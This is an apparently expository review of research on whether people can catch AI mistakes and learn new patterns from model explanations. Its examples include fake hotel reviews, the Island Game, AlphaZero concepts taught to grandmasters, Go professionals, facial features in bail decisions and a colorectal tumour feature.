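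Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the estimate. When the estimate was inaccurate, the chart was also wrong, and the researchers hoped participants would notice the error by comparing the chart with the CV. For example, one chart showed a final grade counting heavily against an applicant even though the grade was above average.

| | Accurate estimates | Inaccurate estimates |
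|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the estimate was, out of 5 | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust out of 5 | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the estimate | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

Hunsicker and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. How unexpected an estimate was accounted for the whole effect of its accuracy on trust, but for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which participants moved further from inaccurate estimates. The researchers suggest that the estimates also acted as anchors, so that people who saw a low estimate gave a lower rating whether or not it surprised them.

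The explanations did not make the errors more noticeable. They had little effect on how people used accurate estimates, but kept people closer to the inaccurate ones. Participants with explanations also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58 without explanations). The CV on the same page gave them everything they needed to catch the mistakes.

The mediation result is less informative than it seems because the researchers controlled the accuracy of the estimates but only measured surprise, and only after participants had given their own ratings. Someone who has just rated an applicant 30 points above the algorithm will naturally call its estimate unexpected, so the measure of surprise may partly reflect disagreement.

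Surprise was a good warning in this experiment because people's expectations were sound. The "true" suitability was an average of ratings by six psychology graduate students, so this was an emulation task. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might correctly challenge a mistaken expectation, but did not test this. If trust depends on surprise and not on accuracy, people would distrust a surprising output as much when it is correct as when it is wrong.

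### Difficult decisions

Users need a sound expectation of their own to catch a model's mistake, and on hard cases they may not have one. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this with 200 people who matched biographies to the same five professions that Chen and colleagues had used. The researchers chose 14 biographies that their model misclassified and measured how difficult each was from the answers people gave without any AI:

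d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five options, a cannot fall below 0.2. If 84% choose the same profession, d is 0.2, and if 52% do, d is 0.6. The score measures how much people disagree, not how often they are wrong, so a biography counts as easy if nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words agreed with the model's wrong answers less often than people who saw only its prediction. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies it appeared to reverse. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also split the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, and found no significant difference within any group in how much each kind of AI support increased agreement with wrong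 answers, so there is only weak evidence of a reversal on hard cases. The experiment measured only responses to wrong predictions, so it can't show whether highlights helped people accept right ones.

### The pooled evidence

Experiments like these differ in their tasks, models and participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

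Neither comparison differed significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that did not. Explanations could still matter, because results varied widely between experiments and an average can hide gains on easy cases and losses on hard ones.

Who was better to begin with mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

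| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to trust themselves. When detecting fake reviews, participants gained 14 points with the AI's help but would have done even better by copying its answers. This result is more relevant to unfamiliar patterns because detecting fake reviews is a discovery task.

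The same researchers have since automated their review, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

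That result qualifies the earlier one but does not overturn it. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call such analyses exploratory and say that they do not establish causes. The checks of the automated extraction were also small. The gain is measured against people working alone, so an explanation that merely made people follow a strong model more often would produce a gain of this kind. The paper reports no such advantage for explanations when the baseline is the better of the person and the AI.

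### Answers that a user can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory for these mixed results, which is that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Under this theory, describing how the model reasoned is not enough. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

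Mazes are one of the exceptions, because finding the way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can trace a marked route and see whether it hits a wall. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with mazes in which explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced overreliance on harder problems. With a hard biography, highlighted words do not settle whether the person is a physician or a surgeon, and more effort may never settle it either.

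The theory fits much of the evidence, but "only" is too strong if the aim is just to improve on unaided people. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, even random highlighting helped people detect fake reviews, although it verified nothing. The theory is more convincing when the aim is for people using the model to outperform both unaided people and the model alone, because that requires them to recognise the model's mistakes.

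An unfamiliar pattern does not make an answer checkable. A user can see that the word "Chicago" appears in a review, but this doesn't tell her whether the review is fake. What she should do then depends on how often the model is right when the two of them disagree. Take the accuracies of 73% for the AI and 55% for people, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is

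(0.73 × 0.45) / (0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 0.55) ≈ 0.69.

If she cannot tell which disagreements are the exceptions, she does best to follow the AI in all of them. Her K would then be zero, the worst possible score for overreliance, even though she made the best use of what she knew. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was a sensible policy. Studies that count only the AI mistakes people accept can make a sensible policy look like a failure.

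She would be justified in overriding the AI only if she saw a sign that is more than about 2.2 times (0.69 / 0.31) as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. In a discovery task, a strange reason may well be too weak a sign, as in the earlier Bayesian example. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, two similar cases that the model had misclassified would have been more than enough, and a user could count them without having any opinion about the pattern.

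## Whether people can learn the new pattern

A user can decide when to follow a model by counting its errors on similar cases, without learning anything about the task. If she learned the pattern itself, she could apply it without the model and might notice where it stops working. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by whether people who read their output get better at the task.

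### Michie's criterion

Michie's scheme has three levels, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes as increasingly demanding:

- Weak machine learning: the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong machine learning: the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a written rule.
- Ultra-strong machine learning: the program also gets the rule across to its user, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

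The comparison in the last level is there because people learn from examples without any help from a machine. A student who reads 50 labelled cases with an explanation of each may improve only because of the labels. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turn the comparison into a number:

effect of explanation = accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone

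Both accuracies come from new cases that people judge on their own after the lesson. A negative result means that the explanation did harm.

Few systems meet Michie's standard. *Learning to Play* (2026) places even AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at the weak level. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) recounts that Michie also thought people can follow an explanation only if it fits within a "human window", the brain's limits on memory and computation.

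Muggleton and colleagues reported the first successful test of the ultra-strong level in 2018. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), their participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned.

### A correct rule that made people worse

Ai and Muggleton were among the researchers who then looked for cases in which a machine's rule does harm. Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses and expressed its strategy as rules. The rules depend on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

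- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once the opponent has blocked it, you should be able to apply the two-move rule.

In three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the rules had no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already knew the game too well and that the schoolchildren had too much to take in. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but the winning combinations no longer appear as lines.

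Participants first chose a move in 15 positions. They then practised on nine more, choosing between two moves each time and learning which was right. Half of the participants also saw words and pictures, based on the program's rules, that explained why the right move worked and the other did not. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions without help.

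The main analysis covers 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. Explanations made no difference to scores in positions that a player could win in one move. In two-move positions, people who had seen explanations did better than people who had only practised (p = 0.028). In three-move positions, the two groups started level, but the scores of those who saw explanations fell (p = 0.005), even though the three-move rule was correct.

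Ai and colleagues explain the results with two conditions for a useful explanation. First, the rule must be short enough to learn. They assume that a learner searches through possible rules, and they count the possibilities as

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic notions and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. For this game m is 4, p is 2 (making a move and counting pairs) and j is 2. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven clauses of the full three-move rule give about 34 billion. Someone who takes in only part of such a rule may play worse than someone who relies on common sense.

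The second condition is that applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails this condition because applying it just means looking for a winning move, which people would do anyway. The two-move rule takes less effort because counting pairs is easier than imagining each reply.

This account fits the results, but the experiment did not test it independently. The researchers used participants' written descriptions of their three-move strategies to estimate how many clauses people can manage, then used that estimate to explain why the three-move rule did harm. A second group, of university students, was too small to help. In the main comparison, seven of them saw explanations and two did not.

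The written descriptions also suggest that people can improve without being able to say what they learned. Among online participants who described their two-move strategies, only 2 of 37 descriptions from the group given explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the other group. Testing learning by asking people to state the rule would therefore have detected almost none.

### Tutorials on fake hotel reviews

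Anyone could work out the rules of the Island Game with enough time. Detecting fake hotel reviews, by contrast, is a discovery task, so people may learn something new from the model. In their 2020 experiments, Lai and colleagues tested whether a short tutorial could teach people the cues their model used.

One tutorial listed guidelines from published research. According to these, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and use more emotional words, verbs and superlatives, while genuine reviews include more physical details, such as the size of the bathroom. Three other tutorials each used ten reviews from the training data. Participants guessed whether each review was fake, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words in red or green. The researchers chose the reviews at random for one of these tutorials, to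 cover as many important words as possible for another, and to repeat important words after a gap for the third. A fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the last set of examples.

In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 new reviews without help, 80 after each of the five kinds of tutorial and 80 after no tutorial. Accuracy was higher with every tutorial than without one, but reached only about 60%. The improvement was significant only for the guidelines and the random examples, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Participants' opinions of the tutorials did not match these results. As many as 90% of those who had the combined tutorial called it useful, although their accuracy was not significantly better than that of the other groups.

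The experiment also lacks the comparison that Michie's criterion requires. No participant studied ten labelled reviews without highlighted words, so some or all of the gain from the examples may have come from the labels.

In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most of them still had some help while judging new reviews. Red and green highlights, which show whether a word points to a fake or a genuine review, raised accuracy to about 70%. Highlights in a single colour did not raise it significantly. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy to the red and green highlights did not raise accuracy significantly further. Of the 320 people who saw red and green highlights, 26 outperformed the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment.

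People therefore did much better with the highlights in front of them than from memory. The tutorial taught them only part of what they could use, and even with help they scored well below the model's 86.3%.

A third experiment compared explanations from this linear model with explanations from BERT, a deep neural network that classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. Participants did better with help from the linear model, even though it was less accurate. Training improved their results whichever explanations they saw. The most accurate model is therefore not always the best one for people to learn from. The difference may come from the explanation method as well as the model, because BERT's highlights were based on its internal attention values or on LIME, which explain predictions less directly than the linear model's weights do.

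### Why "Chicago" puzzled people

Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 graduate students to think aloud while using the tutorials. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why the model had marked particular words. Seven of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", and complained of finding no "rhyme or reason" in the words.

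The students had learned the cue but not the reason for it, which is that reviews of invented stays are vague. Some made up their own reasons to help them remember the words. At least one came close to the real reason, remarking that a review contained nothing specific.

Knowing the reason for a pattern matters most when the setting changes. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, the word "Chicago" may be a specific comparison with another trip, and so a sign of real experience. A reader who knows that vague reviews are suspicious could adjust to this, but one who remembers only that "Chicago" means fake would draw the wrong conclusion.

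The tutorials gave people little chance to discover such limits, because the model had classified all ten example reviews correctly. Lai and colleagues suggest letting people remove or add words and see how the prediction changes. This would teach them more about the model, but they would still need reviews with known origins to learn whether a cue holds in New York.

### Finding ideas in AlphaZero that people lack

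Online participants had half an hour and no background in detecting fake reviews. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked with experts. They looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

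AlphaZero contains a neural network that converts a chess position into long lists of numbers called activations, and a search procedure that explores possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights for the activations z. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find new concepts, they started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the program acquired late in training. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best and compared it with lines that it rated lower. They then solved

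minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ comes from the best line and zₜ⁻ from a worse one. The concept must be at least as present throughout the plan that AlphaZero chose as in the plans it passed over. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so that the concept uses few activations. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every condition, so a working version also needs some minimum gap between the two sides.)

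The researchers checked the general method on puzzle themes that people had already labelled. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the vector for a theme, the program solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence of faithfulness, because it indicates that the network uses such vectors rather than merely containing them. The published check did not cover the new concepts.

Many vectors found this way represent ideas people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier paper by McGrath and colleagues, showed that researchers can recover many human chess concepts from the network, even though it never saw a human game. Other vectors apply to only one position. Two filters removed most of these.

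The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from general improvement in play. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

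The second filter compared the concept with human play. The researchers took 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, passed both through the network and extracted a set of basic vectors from each. They then tried to rebuild the concept from k vectors of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this figure was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

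A concept passes if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do. This doesn't show that no grandmaster knows the concept, since strong players may understand ideas that rarely arise in their games. Schut and colleagues also describe the concepts that pass as often combining known ideas in unusual ways.

### The grandmasters' results

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play but no verbal explanation or label. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept.

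One concept involved provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero's line first sends the bishop further up the board, inviting an enemy pawn to chase it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposes the enemy king enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later, and the sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

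Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the later journal version, add the number of puzzles behind each percentage:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
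| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The last figure comes from the 2023 version. The journal version lists 7 of 15, which would be 47%, but still gives the improvement as 6 points. Both versions report that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this total covers all three phases and counts the second-phase puzzles twice, so each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

Together, the four participants solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 afterwards, out of 51 or 52. Treating every puzzle as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the improvement of about 4 to 40 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the results come from the same four people and 13 concepts and so are not independent.

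The journal version also reports that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles and a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, counted in whole puzzles, cannot average 0.85 with a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is far from conclusive.

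Even if the improvement were certain, it would not show that the grandmasters had learned these concepts. They solved different puzzles before and after teaching, and although the researchers assigned the puzzles at random, one set of 12 could easily be harder than another. The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players who routinely search for such moves are less susceptible to such priming. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the student programs did, but with only four world-class players, the researchers chose to cover more concepts instead. They call the result a proof of concept.

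### Seeing the move and not playing it

A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is a reasonable guide to good play. But this scoring can overstate or understate what someone has learned.

Counting correct moves can overstate learning because a player may choose the right move for a different reason. In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed the quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In the third phase, the same player met another puzzle on the same concept, gaining space instead of recovering lost material. The player rejected AlphaZero's move because one reply seemed to keep the opponent's extra material safe. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept.

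Scoring only the chosen move can also hide learning. In their comments on the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have learned the concept but still preferred strategies they knew better. The paper does not report how often this happened, or how often players mentioned and rejected AlphaZero's moves before the teaching, so we cannot tell from the comments how much the scores underestimate learning.

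Rejecting the move may also have been sensible. AlphaZero chooses moves that are strongest if both sides play well and can calculate through complicated positions. Human players have limited time and energy, so they sometimes accept a slightly worse move that makes mistakes less likely. A grandmaster could understand why AlphaZero's move is strongest but doubt that they could handle what follows. The three-move rule in the Island Game raises the same difficulty, since a person may understand a pattern but lack the capacity to use it.

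### Go players after AlphaGo

The record of experts learning from superhuman programs is much larger in Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised both him and the commentators with the now-famous move 37. Professionals have since been able to study many such moves.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better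 decisions.

This is the best evidence that experts can absorb machine-found patterns on a large scale, but it comes from history, not an experiment. Other things changed in Go during those years, and no comparable group of professionals went without the programs. The measure also favours players who imitate a program, whether or not they understand its moves. The rise in new moves is some evidence against simple copying, since a move that many players have memorised soon stops being new. But a program's move would still count as new the first time a player copied it in a real game.

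If the programs caused the improvement, their explanations may have contributed little. A Go program typically shows a player which moves it rates highest, how likely each is to win and how play might continue, but it doesn't give reasons in words. The grandmasters learned from similar material, but they had only a few puzzles per concept, while Go professionals could use a program to analyze thousands of positions and test what they learned in their own games.

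### Taking up what one already believes

Go players who ignore a strong new move risk losing to someone who uses it. In other fields, people may seldom find out that they were wrong to dismiss a pattern, so what they learn from an explanation may depend on what they already believed.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz studied this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* (2023). Laypeople played an investment game in one, and real estate professionals estimated the listing prices of German apartments in the other. Participants made their decisions alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of how much each feature contributed to them.

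In a study by Bauer and colleagues, explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information and their general beliefs about how that information relates to the outcome. These changes also affected decisions in related tasks, so people had learned something that lasted beyond the case in front of them. But they adjusted their beliefs more readily when an explanation confirmed what they already thought. The researchers warn that misconceptions can therefore persist and even build up.

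This can happen even when the explanations are balanced overall. Suppose an estate agent believes a balcony adds a lot to the price of a flat, and puts the figure at €20,000. Half of the explanations she sees give €30,000 and half give €10,000, so their average matches her estimate. If she moves halfway towards every figure that supports a large effect and ignores the others, what she learns from the model raises her estimate to €25,000, then €27,500, and on towards €30,000, further and further from the average of the explanations.

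Users are less likely to accept an unfamiliar pattern if it contradicts their beliefs, even though accepting it would change their judgement the most. Their caution is sound only when their existing beliefs are well supported, as the neurologists' beliefs about dementia were.

### Learning the wrong reason

People can also learn something false from explanations. Spitzer and colleagues tested this in *Don't Be Fooled*, a 2024 study with 160 participants. An AI gave some participants correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They performed worse when they later did the task without the AI, because they had picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations. Incorrect explanations also reduced performance while people were still working with the AI.

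This harm differs from the one in the Island Game, where the explanation was correct but too complicated. A learner who gets lost in a long rule may notice that she is confused. But an incorrect explanation can be short and clear, and it seems more reliable each time the advice that comes with it turns out to be right.

Suppose a model relies on the word "Chicago" to correctly identify a review as fake, but the program highlights "bathroom" as the reason. A reader who follows the verdict will be right about this review. But if she remembers the reason, she will then mistrust reviews that describe the bathroom, which are more likely to be genuine. Nobody could detect this from her accuracy with the model, because the mistakes start when she judges reviews without it.

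## How real discoveries are told from false ones

Someone who has learned a false reason from an explanation may not find the mistake by studying the explanation more closely, so somebody has to test the pattern itself. Turning an odd signal in a model into knowledge others can rely on takes several steps, and researchers seldom complete them all.

| Step | What success shows | What can go wrong |
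|---|---|---|
| Extract the pattern from the model | The model has learned something specific | The explanation marks something the model does not use |
| Put it into words or images | People can state the pattern | The words reflect the viewer's own ideas, or cover only part of the signal |
| Ask other people to recognise it | The pattern does not depend on who named it | People apply the same name to different things |
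| Check it on fresh data | It was not an accident of the training cases | The new data share a flaw with the old |
| Look for a hidden cause | The obvious rival explanations fail | Nobody recorded the real cause, or thought of it |
| Replicate it elsewhere | It holds for other people, places and equipment | The second team measures something slightly different |
| Intervene | Changing the feature changes the outcome | The experiment is impractical, unethical or too unlike real life |

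The asthma rule would have passed the check on new data from the same hospitals and failed only when doctors looked for a hidden cause. The number of checks a pattern needs depends on whether people will use it to forecast or to intervene.

### What a model saw in defendants' faces

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) completed more of these steps than most researchers do. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants await trial in jail. By law, the decision is supposed to depend on the risk a defendant poses. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and one version saw only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot.

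The judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants in the test data. The quarter of defendants with the highest chance of jail, as predicted from their faces, were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter with the lowest. People arrested for violent crimes were only 4.8 points more likely to be jailed than people arrested for non-violent ones.

The model with all the available information had an AUC of 0.780, and the model with only the mug shot had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

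(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictable part of the decisions. By another measure, R² (the share of variation that a predictor explains), the figure is about 27%. Either way, this is a large share of a small amount. Judges' decisions are hard to predict, and the mug shot alone explains only about 3% of the variation in them.

The model's predictions might only reflect known biases. To check, the researchers compared them with each defendant's gender, age, race and skin tone, and with four traits that psychologists already knew to matter, such as how trustworthy a face looks. They also paid people to look at pairs of mug shots and guess which defendant the judge had jailed. These guesses should reflect anything people can sense in a face, even if they cannot describe it. People guessed right only 51.4% of the time. Together, the known features and the guesses explained 22.3%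 of the variation in the model's predictions, and gender accounted for most of that 22.3%.

The other 78% could have been noise, so the researchers checked the model's prediction against the judges' actual decisions. The prediction explained 3.3% of the variation in those decisions, about twice as much as the known features did (1.6%). Its predictive power fell only slightly when the researchers controlled for the known features and the guesses. The model had therefore found a new pattern that nobody could yet describe.

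### Turning the signal into words

Heat maps did not help. When the researchers tried one on a model that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. Even a map that marked a single region, as in the melanoma example, would not show how the face would have to change to alter the prediction.

Ludwig and Mullainathan instead altered faces to change the model's prediction. Changing pixels freely produces images that no longer look like faces, so they first trained a second model, G, on the mug shots to turn a list of numbers w into a realistic synthetic face. The procedure then repeatedly changes w slightly in the direction that raises or lowers m(G(w)), the face's predicted chance of jail, fastest. The result is a pair of similar faces that differ mainly in whatever affects the prediction. In one pair, the predicted chances of jail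 were 13% and 41%.

Researchers who look at such pairs of faces themselves may see whatever they already have in mind, as people do with ink blots. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked online participants to name the difference. They first tested the method on age, a feature everyone knows. Participants who were told only that the faces differed in some hidden way learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

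For the jail predictions, 54 participants each saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk of jail, and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy was little better than chance at first and reached 67% after 30 pairs. They were also asked what differed between the faces, and three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted their descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

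The researchers then repeated the procedure to find a second feature. They trained a new model on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed and had similar skin tones, so it could not rely on either. Another 52 participants looked at faces altered with this model, and about 22% of their comments described how heavy or full the face was.

### How much the two names explained

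Participants could have agreed on a name for the pattern and still been wrong about what the model used. A separate group of 343 people therefore rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, and the researchers also collected ratings of how heavy the faces looked. The model tended to predict a lower chance of jail for defendants rated as better groomed or heavier-faced, and judges did release them more often.

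| Explained by | Variation in the model's predictions | Variation in judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both new features | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Known features, people's guesses and both new features | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| The model's own prediction | – | 3.3% |

The two named features explain 6% of the variation in the model's predictions. Even with everything else people knew or could guess, nearly three quarters of the variation remains unexplained. Some of that may be noise, and some may be features that nobody has named. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the procedure could continue, but they stopped at two because they wanted to show that it works.

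The 6% figure may be somewhat low because noisy ratings make a feature look less important than it is. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14. The test data had about 11 ratings per photograph, so the average rating has a reliability of about 0.64 by the standard formula for averages, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), with k = 11 and r = 0.14.

The evidence is also stronger for a heavy face than for grooming. The link between a heavy face and release hardly changed when the researchers controlled for grooming, the known features and people's guesses. The link between grooming and release fell by half when they added the other features, and just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Grooming is a good description of part of what the model uses, but it may add little to what psychologists already knew about judges.

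To test whether the features were new to professionals, the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. These professionals predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the model did, each explaining about 1.7% of the variation. Together they explained 3.4%, almost the sum of the two, so the professionals and the model seem to have used different information. This result is rough because it rests on only 360 forecasts. The study tests novelty more directly than the AlphaZero study did, because the researchers asked the professionals themselves.

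### Looking for another cause

A tidy appearance might be a sign of something else that judges respond to, such as sobriety, mental health or wealth. Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests, and for ratings of mental health and social status that participants made from the mug shots. The two features still predicted the judges' decisions. But a photograph is a poor guide to mental health or income, so the ratings are a weaker check than real records would be.

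Judges might also have a good reason to look at faces, if faces reveal who is likely to reoffend. The researchers tested this with a rough calculation:

- When predicted risk of rearrest rises by one unit, the detention rate rises by 0.6103.
- When the prediction from the face rises by one unit, the detention rate rises by 0.6963.
- If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the prediction from the face should therefore go with a rise in rearrest of 0.6963 / 0.6103, or about 1.14.

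Among released defendants, the actual rise in rearrest was 0.61. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. For the rise across all defendants to reach 1.14, the rise among those in jail would have to be about 2.88, nearly five times as high as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake.

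The researchers also ran an experiment in which online participants acted as judges and chose which of two people to jail. They randomly assigned charges and criminal records to synthetic faces, and randomly varied how well-groomed and how heavy the faces looked. Participants were more likely to jail people with worse records, and also people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects of grooming and heaviness were as large as moving a defendant up 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively, in predicted risk.

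Random assignment rules out the possibility that tidier people merely had better records. But the participants were not judges, and altering a face to look heavier may change something else too. A test with real judges could vary how clearly they see defendants. In Chicago, for example, defendants appear by video, and the court has already changed the screen size. The data also come from one county, so judges elsewhere may not respond to the same features.

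The procedure produced two hypotheses worth testing, as Ludwig and Mullainathan say. They insist that generating a hypothesis and testing it are separate tasks.

### A tumour feature that pathologists learned to see

A pattern in colorectal cancer has come closer to general acceptance. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model to predict how long patients would survive from microscope slides of their tumours. They then grouped small patches of the slides that looked alike and checked which groups had high risk scores. The highest-scoring group showed tumour cells next to fat, and its patches had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. The researchers called this pattern the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of it in a patient's slides was strongly related to survival in its own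 right.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the feature. Three people who were not anatomic pathologists looked at 200 patches and correctly identified whether the feature was present in 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of them. Two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%. The pathologists may have had more competing ideas about what to look for, but five people are too few to show that expertise hindered them.

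The two pathologists agreed on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either was right. On a yes-or-no question, these figures imply that they made the same mistake on about 16 of the 200 patches. They seem to have learned a shared, usable idea of the feature that is close to the model's grouping but not identical to it.

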